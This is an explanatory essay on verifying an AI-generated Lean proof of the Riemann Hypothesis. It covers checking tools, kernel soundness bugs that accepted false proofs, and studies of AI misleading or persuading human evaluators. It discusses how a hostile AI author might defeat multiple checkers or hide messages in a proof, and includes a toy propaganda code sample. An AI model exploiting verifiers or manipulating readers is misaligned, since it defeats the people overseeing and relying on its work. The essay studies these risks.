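These gains don't depend on anyone's taste in proofs, and they accumulate. The Simons Foundation points out that mathematicians can build on a formalised result with confidence wherever it was published, so an unknown author's theorem is as usable as a famous one's. Checking by people, the usual alternative, is also less reliable than is sometimes supposed. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, warn that proofs are now so sophisticated that they stretch the limits of human comprehension, and see proof assistants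 as a way to bring practice back into line with the official definition of a proof. For Alpöge's proof, there is no realistic alternative to machine checking. He says a printed version would be far too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

People have sometimes expected too much from merely knowing that a result is true. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* predicted sweeping consequences across mathematics, including in cryptography and nuclear physics. Schmieg's view that the result means nothing for cryptography suggests that some of those consequences would have to come from the methods in the proof, if they come at all. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist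 at UCLA, said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between existing areas. Mathematicians can't learn either from a certificate that nobody has read.

Software is a much better case for certificates. Suppose the developers of a messaging app want to be sure that no message ever arrives garbled. They could ask for a proof of this:

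```
theorem round_trip (k m : BitVec 128) :
    decrypt k (encrypt k m) = m
```

The theorem is that for every key k and every message m of 128 binary digits, decrypting the encrypted message gives back m. A toy version of `encrypt` flips each digit of the message wherever the key has a 1. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. Decryption flips the same digits again and restores 1011. The theorem is true because flipping a digit twice leaves it unchanged, and there is nothing more to understand about it.

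Real encryption code is far more complicated because it has to run fast on many kinds of phone. A proof about it would be long, and most of the proof would show that no number gets too big for its slot in memory and that no loop runs past the end of a list. The developers need all those steps to be right, but hardly any of them would want to spend a month reading about list indices, and they would learn very little from it that they could use elsewhere.

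They do need to read the theorem. If `encrypt` and `decrypt` both returned their input unchanged, `round_trip` would still be true, but anyone who intercepted the messages could read them. So the developers also need a theorem about secrecy, which is harder to state and usually rests on the unproved assumption that some calculation is too slow for an attacker. They also have to make sure that the functions in Lean match the program that phones run. Neither theorem would cover how long the program takes to encrypt a message, which can reveal information about the key.

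The developers can change the code without knowing the reasons behind a formal proof, because they can run Lean again to see which steps no longer work. With an ordinary proof, they would probably need the reasons. In slides on this advantage, de Moura quotes Tao's remark that 90% of the lines may still be fine. An AI can then repair the rest, and the kernel checks the result as strictly as before.

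### What mathematicians expected to feel

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, an interviewer had been asking mathematicians how they would react if an AI proved the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean and no human could understand the proof. The news site HeadTopics has a Japanese summary of their answers.

Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a Lean proof 20 billion tokens long that nobody could read would not be, for him, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (a token is a word or part of a word). Kevin Buzzard, who has done much to promote Lean, imagined pressing a button and getting a billion lines that define one function and number after another, with no explanation of why, and found the idea funny. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that he does mathematics because he wants to understand. An enormous proof would not satisfy him, and he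 would ask the AI how it had done it.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said he would check that the formal statement really was the Riemann Hypothesis and run the proof through several independent kernels to see whether they agreed. If that gave him high confidence, he would regard the proof as a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Researchers could then study it piece by piece. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind accepted that something might be proved without being understood, but he expected AI to become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. He had already learned things about his own field from language models' patient explanations.

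Ellenberg and de Moura disagree less than it may seem. De Moura is talking about whether people would know that the theorem is true, and Ellenberg about whether he would have what he wants from a proof. Someone could agree with both, and Kontorovich comes close, since he also said that intuition can be wrong and that people need rigorous proofs to catch its mistakes.

They do differ on what would happen next. De Moura and Brown expect understanding to follow once people have a correct proof and good tools. The four-colour theorem is a reason not to count on that because, as Tao told the interviewer, it still has no conceptually clear proof half a century after the computer proof. But nobody in 1976 could ask the computer to explain its proof, so the comparison may be unfair to Brown. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel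 the idea that good writing needs a theory of mind, a sense of what the reader is thinking, and that AI still lacks one. If AI acquires one, it could explain proofs better, but an untrustworthy AI could also use it to manipulate readers.

This makes Kontorovich's response awkward, though almost any curious person would also ask the AI how it did it. The AI has even more freedom in an English explanation than in a Lean proof, and no kernel can check the explanation. In an example on de Moura's slides, Claude proves that there are infinitely many primes and then describes the proof's structure in ordinary language. People can replay the proof in Lean without the AI, but they can't do that with the description.

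All of them were answering a hypothetical question, and some may have changed their minds since November. They also love the subject. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that a proof too complex to read in a lifetime would make him more confident of something he already strongly believed, but wouldn't change a mathematician's life very much. An engineer who had been waiting for the same proof before releasing a product would probably have answered differently.

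### A test

Before reading an AI's proof, people can write down the next decision that depends on the theorem, then ask whether that decision might change if someone replaced the proof with a completely different valid one they would never see. If it might, they need to know why the theorem is true; otherwise, they only need to know that it is true.

Whatever the proof looks like, a number theorist will delete "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true" from a paper, and the app developers will release their program once they are happy with the theorem. But a number theorist choosing what to work on next will care a great deal about which proof was found. If it reveals a new link between primes and some branch of geometry, she may want to spend the next five years on that branch, while a different proof might lead her elsewhere. Knowing only that a file passed a check doesn't help a lecturer who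 wants to teach the theorem.

People can make some decisions without knowing why a theorem holds, even when those decisions seem to require it. Suppose the railway proof assumes that every train can stop within 400 metres, and in wet weather one of them takes 410. The theorem no longer applies. An engineer who understood the proof might see at once that the extra ten metres don't matter, because the signals leave plenty of room. Without understanding the proof, she could ask the AI to prove a new theorem with a limit of 450 metres. She could even test different limits to find where the guarantee stops holding, although a failure to find a proof wouldn't mean that the railway was unsafe. Certificates that are easy to produce can replace a lot of understanding when people can state the alternatives they care about, but they are much less help to a researcher who doesn't yet know what the alternatives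 are.

The test may also give different answers for the same theorem. In that case people can use the certificate straight away for decisions that depend only on whether the theorem is true, and look for reasons separately. Those reasons don't have to come from the AI's text. According to Understanding AI, on the day that Alpöge announced his result, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, and it may be wrong. If it is right, a number theorist who wants ideas could get them from a person's proof. Meanwhile people can leave the AI's 17 million lines unread, because they can still read a stored proof in ten years but can't undo having read it.

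## Checking the proof without reading it

Leaving Alpöge's 17 million lines unread makes sense only if people have another good reason to believe they are correct. Even careful reading can leave doubt. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that spheres can't be packed more tightly than a greengrocer stacks oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and ended up 99% sure of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, and he didn't finish until 2014.

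Volunteers ran most of the computer checks for the Riemann Hypothesis within two days. But "checked in Lean" can mean several things. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions on Xena to ask about any such claim. Does the formal statement match the theorem in words? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? Buzzard had in mind the hundreds of papers that OpenAI had released in October, many with Lean code. A sign error had already forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. He noted that nobody had yet run all the tests on many of the others.

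### Is the formal statement right?

Only a person can answer this one. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the text to read is already in Mathlib, and it is short:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number, s, into another. If the real part of s is greater than 1, zeta of s is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on for ever, and a standard method extends the function to every other s except 1. In words, the definition is that if zeta of s is 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

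Every clause needs some thought. The natural numbers in Lean include 0, which made the naive version of Fermat's Last Theorem false, so the definition uses n + 1 to make the list of excluded points start at −2. Without the clause excluding those points, the statement would be false, because zeta is 0 at −2. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even zeta at 1, where the true function has none, so the definition excludes that point too. Lean treats 1 / 2 as a division of real numbers because the other side of the equation, the real part of s, is a real number. If it were a division of natural numbers, the answer would be rounded down to 0.

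The reader also has to trust `riemannZeta`, whose definition is much longer. The Lean and Mathlib communities point out that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Alpöge used it unchanged, so nobody had to open his files to find out what he was claiming to prove.

Another way to test a definition is to see what follows from it. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers: for every n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

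e^γ · n · log log n

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation and obtained Robin's inequality, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. If Mathlib's statement had been some much weaker claim under the same name, nobody could have got from there to Robin's inequality without proving the Riemann Hypothesis on the way. The inequality is also easier to read in Lean, since it involves only divisors, logarithms and one constant.

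Few theorems have statements this easy to check. The Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib just to state in Lean. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

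This is partly right, because a definition that left a group off the list would make the theorem impossible to prove. But a definition that let in too much would make it easier to prove. So somebody has to read those 5,600 lines, which means reading an AI's text even if nobody reads the proof. A certificate can go entirely unread only if people wrote the definitions.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians also dispute whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which Lean accepts, answers the original question.

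### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean file runs its tactics and sends the resulting proof to the kernel. No one has to read the proof, but the computer must be powerful enough to compile it. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He tried to compile the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of his machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. The machine soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about its work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

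A project can compile without errors even if Lean never checks the proof of the main theorem, because the build may leave out the file that contains it. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes checking that this file is part of the build.

Volunteers unpacked Alpöge's 14-part archive into 175,187 files, which contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. All the files compiled, and dozens of people reported the same result. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the original output exactly. The match means that all these people were testing the same proof. They also compared the Mathlib files in the build with the official ones, byte for byte, and found no difference, so nobody had changed the definition of the zeta function.

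Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* had expected this kind of review to take weeks.

### Does it prove that statement?

A library of 17 million lines can introduce thousands of definitions, and one of them might attach a familiar name to something new. A person who opened the last file and saw the words `RiemannHypothesis` could then be looking at a different theorem. Reading the whole library would reveal this, but there is a much cheaper way. Someone writes a short challenge file, roughly like this:

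```
import Mathlib

theorem goal : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The placeholder `sorry` marks where the proof will go. The file imports only Mathlib, so nothing in the AI's code can affect its meaning. A program called comparator then finds the theorem of the same name in the AI's code and checks whether the two statements match, including every definition they depend on. It also checks whether the proof uses only axioms from a list the person supplies. The documentation on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, gives a list with Lean's three standard axioms: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

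The person has to read the challenge file and the list of axioms, and the machine checks the rest. In Alpöge's case, the community wrote the challenge file. Comparator and a second, independent tool both found that the statement of his theorem matched Mathlib's exactly. The five main theorems in his archive depend only on the three standard axioms.

An extra axiom can be legitimate. On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems. Its Lean code openly assumes three results from the literature as axioms. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check found that the code compiles and uses exactly those three. Someone still has to confirm that each axiom matches the published theorem it is supposed to represent. If an axiom is even slightly stronger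 than the theorem, it may be false, and then the proof establishes nothing. So people need to read a new axiom at least as carefully as the statement being proved.

### Is the proof valid?

This question matters even though compiling already involves the kernel, because during compilation the kernel runs alongside the author's own code, and a hostile author could try to interfere with it. The Lean Language Reference treats the blue check marks that appear beside a theorem in the editor as enough for everyday work by honest people, but recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside the kernel, since repaired, that let Lean display the check marks beside a nonsensical proof.

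For Alpöge's proof, volunteers ran the main tests on an inert export. This is a file that lists the definitions and proof steps that came out of the build. A checker treats it as data and doesn't run any of it, so malicious code in the original files couldn't reach the checker. Several different kernels then went through the proof. By 22 November their results looked like this:

| Kernel | Origin | Result |
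|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | Accepted every file separately; run on the whole export unfinished |
| nanoda | Independent project, in Rust | Accepted the whole export |
| lean4lean | Independent project, in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| con-leche | Claude, under human supervision, in Lean | Accepted the whole export |
| con-ron | AI translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted the whole export |

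Nanoda needed only 28 minutes, running 80 threads at once. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier's more detailed account, from a day later, lists the official kernel's run on the whole export as still in progress, along with the last stages of comparator. The discrepancy probably doesn't matter much, because the official kernel had accepted every file individually and other kernels had accepted the whole export. Buzzard, though, was waiting for comparator to finish.

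Some of Alpöge's code also uses tactics that skip the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so using more than one kernel was sensible. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who kept the public log of all these tests, put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero".

### What the certificate covers

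The communities certified the classical Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Alpöge's other four theorems extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta with some terms dropped or changed. One example is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ⋯, which helps describe how the primes divide between those one more than a multiple of 4, like 13, and those one less, like 11. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the comparison tools matched all five theorems to their intended statements, but the joint certificate mentions only the first.

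Mathematicians often use "Generalised Riemann Hypothesis" for much larger families of functions than Alpöge's theorems cover. Anyone who wants to delete "if the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis is true" from a paper therefore has to find out which version the paper needs. The kernel will enforce this if the paper is in Lean, but a person has to check if it is in English.

Alpöge's own description of the proof was less reliable than the code. In the accompanying four-page note, he mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he said that it had been a joke and apologised for the confusion. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Some people took this as an admission that the proof was in trouble. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports that he was baffled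 and pointed out that the proof had passed verification days earlier. Volunteers had counted the files and lines of code themselves, and no check had relied on his page count. He had also written that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. That would be alarming for an ordinary proof, but the kernels' results don't depend on what the author understands.

The code soon became far shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines that they meant to be readable and another of about 76,000 lines. Both prove the same five theorems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors, and that Sutherland's tests also went well. At fifty lines to the page, the compact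 version would fill about 1,500 pages. A determined person could read that much Lean, whereas the original archive was too long for anyone to read.

By 1 December critics had raised points of terminology and technique but no substantiated error that would undermine the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules normally require publication in a recognised journal, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and no journal has yet published a complete account that people can read. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* adds that the institute has moved the problem from its "unsolved" list to its "active"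 list, but this summary credits the proof to the wrong mathematician. The two-year wait makes sense for a proof whose mistakes only readers can find. It is harder to justify as a test of Alpöge's proof, but it would give people time to find out what the proof contains.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

All of this relies on the kernels, and in the summer of 2026 the official one turned out to have several serious bugs. On 22 July Lean's developers repaired a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Anything follows from `False`, including both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation. People who used comparator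 were safe from this bug.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, made with AI assistance and with no placeholders. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture. The disproof relied on a mistake in how Lean's kernel handled certain data types. According to Leonardo de Moura's account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on 28 July, and the developers released a fix an hour after his report.

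This bug survived the export, so comparator with only the official kernel would have accepted the false proof. Nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and The Lean Language Reference records that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both. In August the developers fixed more bugs in the kernel. De Moura published two accounts of the bugs that month, which is why people tend to date the affair to August.

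Hindustan Times makes the usual argument for having several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a good argument about accidents, because a person who makes an honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger a kernel bug, let alone two unrelated bugs at once. The argument is weaker when the author may be looking for bugs, since the author can study every checker in advance and try to write one file that defeats them all. Kumar's demonstration involved two kernels. Doing the same to five would be harder, but nobody can calculate how much harder for an AI that is very good at finding flaws in software.

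It also helped that the false theorem was surprising, because people look hard at a disproof of something they believe. If the same bug had produced a proof of the Collatz conjecture, which most mathematicians think is true, they might have been slower to suspect it. Nearly everyone believed the Riemann Hypothesis too, so the plausibility of a theorem is no protection against a false proof from an AI that knows what mathematicians expect.

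Because the export is a fixed file, people can keep it and recheck it whenever someone repairs a kernel or writes a new one. An author can prepare for the checkers that exist on the day of release but can hardly prepare for one written two years later.

### A checker written by Claude

In October Lean's developers responded to the bugs with new tools. A single command now exports a proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox, and its strictest setting uses all the kernels in the table. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which all of them are true. `False` isn't true in any model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

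Such a theorem covers every file that con-leche could receive, whereas tests cover only the files that someone has tried. It rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the checker, the kind that caused the trouble in July, but not mistakes in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. For that reason Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the non-profit that develops it, used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's.

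Claude wrote the checker con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Claude also found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Someone who distrusts Claude will want to know why they should trust a checker that Claude wrote.

Part of the answer is that the consistency proof is another certificate, which the official kernel has checked, and people can read the theorem. But con-leche was needed because the official kernel had bugs, so each program is being used to justify trust in the other. If the official kernel still has a hidden bug, Claude's consistency proof could exploit it, and con-leche would then be no more trustworthy than before.

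A suspicious person can escape this loop by excluding everything an AI wrote. Excluding con-leche and con-ron leaves the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, all of which accepted Alpöge's proof. Con-leche's theorem is also an ordinary Lean theorem, so anyone can check its proof with nanoda and lean4lean. To fool someone who does all this, Claude would need a flaw in each of the three remaining kernels. People would have had the same protection if con-leche didn't exist, and it is already considerable. Con-leche adds to that protection for anyone who accepts those results, and doesn't reduce it for anyone else.

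A more worrying possibility is that Lean's logical rules are inconsistent. All five kernels apply the same rules, so a contradiction in the rules would affect them all, however carefully people had written the kernels. Con-leche's theorem is meant to exclude this by connecting whatever the rules allow to a model in set theory. But its proof is in Lean, and inconsistent rules would let Lean prove anything, including that con-leche is consistent.

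This problem calls for an argument from outside Lean rather than more kernels, and one exists. The proof about con-leche follows a model of Lean's rules that Mario Carneiro, a logician and the creator of lean4lean, worked out in his 2019 thesis. He wrote it in ordinary mathematical prose, so other logicians can read it and look for mistakes. A system designed to make reading unnecessary therefore still depends on a human proof that somebody needs to have read. That is worthwhile because experts have to study the proof only once, and the result then covers every Lean proof, whether a person or an AI writes it.

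Carneiro's argument also relies on a suitable form of set theory being consistent. This has to be assumed, because Gödel showed that a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Very few mathematicians doubt the assumption, and if it turned out to be false, much of ordinary mathematics would be in trouble along with Lean.

Length may be more of a practical problem than logic. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of using external kernels won't scale to that size. His team is working on more compact exports and on checkers that recheck only what has changed. If proofs outgrow the checkers in the meantime, people can ask for a shorter proof before accepting a longer one. Sernau and his colleagues took five days to get a shorter proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

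## Judging what reading could do to the reader

Suppose a number theorist reads one of the shorter versions of the Riemann proof after the kernels have accepted it, along with an English explanation the AI wrote for her. She might come away believing something false about the argument. She might change her mind about an unrelated subject, such as how closely people need to supervise AI. Or she might learn the AI's way of thinking about primes, start using its definitions and spend years on the problems they suggest. People could call any of these manipulation, but the evidence and the protection a kernel gives differ for each.

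### Believing a false step

The kernels protect her from false steps in the Lean code, but not in the English explanation. The explanation could give the wrong reason for a true lemma, or claim that the method also works for a larger family of functions when it doesn't. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes this distinction for ten OpenAI results. It identifies no confirmed, uncorrected substantive error in the main results, but warns that the Lean code covers only the propositions written in it, and that people haven't independently reconstructed every informal proof.

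Style used to give readers some warning of bad mathematics. Terence Tao told Live Science, for its article *'Proof by intimidation'*, that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI proofs graded by people, contains more than 1,700 wrong solutions, of which only 114 include an admission of failure. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. In a test described in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), AI systems failed on nearly all of ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished research but still produced long, well-typeset proofs.

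Today's models are much better than those. Human graders also did well on the corpus, with 90.4% of their judgements correct according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025). But a grader looks for mistakes, and someone reading an explanation of a theorem she knows is true has less reason to look for them.

An older experiment tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models against automatic stand-ins for such ratings and then had people judge the results. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide whether an answer about a long story was right. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers a model gave before this training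 and 65.1% of those it gave afterwards. With a different stand-in, the share accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Ten students, who had ten minutes to judge a computer program, accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs written before training and 47.9% of those written afterwards. The training had hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems in their post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the program that scored the answers wasn't given the story. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and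 made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They tried this in only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human participants, and they still think the general risk is plausible.

The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Its findings about people are still useful for the safety argument, which is about an author that might mislead deliberately. They give some idea of how people in a hurry cope with text that training has optimised to sound right.

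The faulty programs also show the benefit of a kernel, which rejects a false step however tangled the writing is. After training, the models wrote tangled code that the students couldn't easily follow, so the students ran a few tests of their own instead, and the faulty programs passed.

Training can make a model's work hard to read without any intent to hide something. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. They were slower and less accurate on the trained model's work than on the original model's. Developers who reward a model only when Lean accepts its proofs are training it in a similar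 way, so an unreadable proof isn't evidence of bad intent.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models in a game. A small model learned to predict which solutions were correct, while a larger one was trained to write both correct solutions that the small model would accept and wrong ones that would fool it. Over several rounds, the correct solutions became easier for people to judge. By the end, the larger model's solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct, though less often correct than those of the model trained only on correctness. People also got worse at spotting the deliberately wrong solutions. That result comes from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers call it potentially flawed. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the loss of accuracy by training a second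 model to rewrite finished solutions so that they are easier to check, but leaves tests on people to future work.

More recent studies look directly at explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed people answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted about 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was right accepted about 57%, and those who saw arguments both for and against it accepted about 47%.

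The difference between 54% and 57% is about three answers in a hundred, so it hardly shows that explanations mislead people. The one-sided explanations did make people accept more answers overall, including more of the correct ones. Other studies point in different directions:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations seemed to make people follow an AI's predictions more often without making their decisions more accurate.
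- *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is more encouraging. On questions from the American law school entrance test, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its explanation and only 27.5% when they saw just its answer.
- In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate in the cases where the model's guess was wrong.

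Arguments on both sides therefore seem worth having, but an exposition of a proof normally gives only one side. Nobody asks for the case against a theorem that five proof-checking kernels have accepted. A reader could still challenge the explanation, for instance by asking for an example where the method it describes would fail.

Unlike these readers, the number theorist has a formal proof beside her, and she can ask which lemma in the Lean code corresponds to a sentence in the English. If she believes a false explanation, she will also tend to run into trouble when she tries to extend the argument and Lean rejects the result, so the belief is most likely to last if she never uses it.

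### Being moved on other matters

Mathematics has no comparable check on opinions about politics or AI. The best evidence that AI can change such opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

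| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

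The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. It made around 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

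The effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. But the participants had short conversations, whereas a mathematician might work with an AI's explanations every day for a year. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

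The researchers had also told the AI to persuade people, and each conversation was about the topic on which they were measuring people's views. To influence the number theorist's views on AI supervision, an AI would have to bring up the subject in a text about the zeta function without making her suspicious. She would know that an AI had written the text, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Her expertise might not help much either, because it is in number theory. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), AI-written arguments changed how plausible people rated an answer even on common-sense questions, where people are supposed to be the experts.

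### How much room a formal proof leaves

A sceptic can reasonably say that all this has little to do with Lean code. Here is a crude attempt at propaganda:

```
-- Bigger AI systems are safer, so reviewers can relax.
theorem bigger_is_safer (old new : Nat) (h : old ≤ new) :
    old ≤ new + 1 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le h
```

The comment is an opinion, and the name of the theorem repeats it. Neither has anything to do with the mathematics, which is that if one number is at most another, it is also at most one more than the other. A short program can delete the comment and replace the names:

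```
theorem t1 (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ b + 1 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le h
```

The kernel accepts both versions. If AI persuades mainly by making lots of claims, it could hardly persuade anyone with the second version, whose only claim is a true one about numbers. Alpöge's original archive had no comments. The AI could still hide a message in the order of the lemmas, but a message that a reader doesn't notice can't frighten or flatter her. The sceptic can add that the proof can't respond to the reader, whereas an AI in a conversation can try another argument when one fails.

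This seems right about today's AI and about a reader who looks only at the stripped code. It is less reassuring about the far more capable AI in the safety argument, which might be able to affect a reader without making claims.

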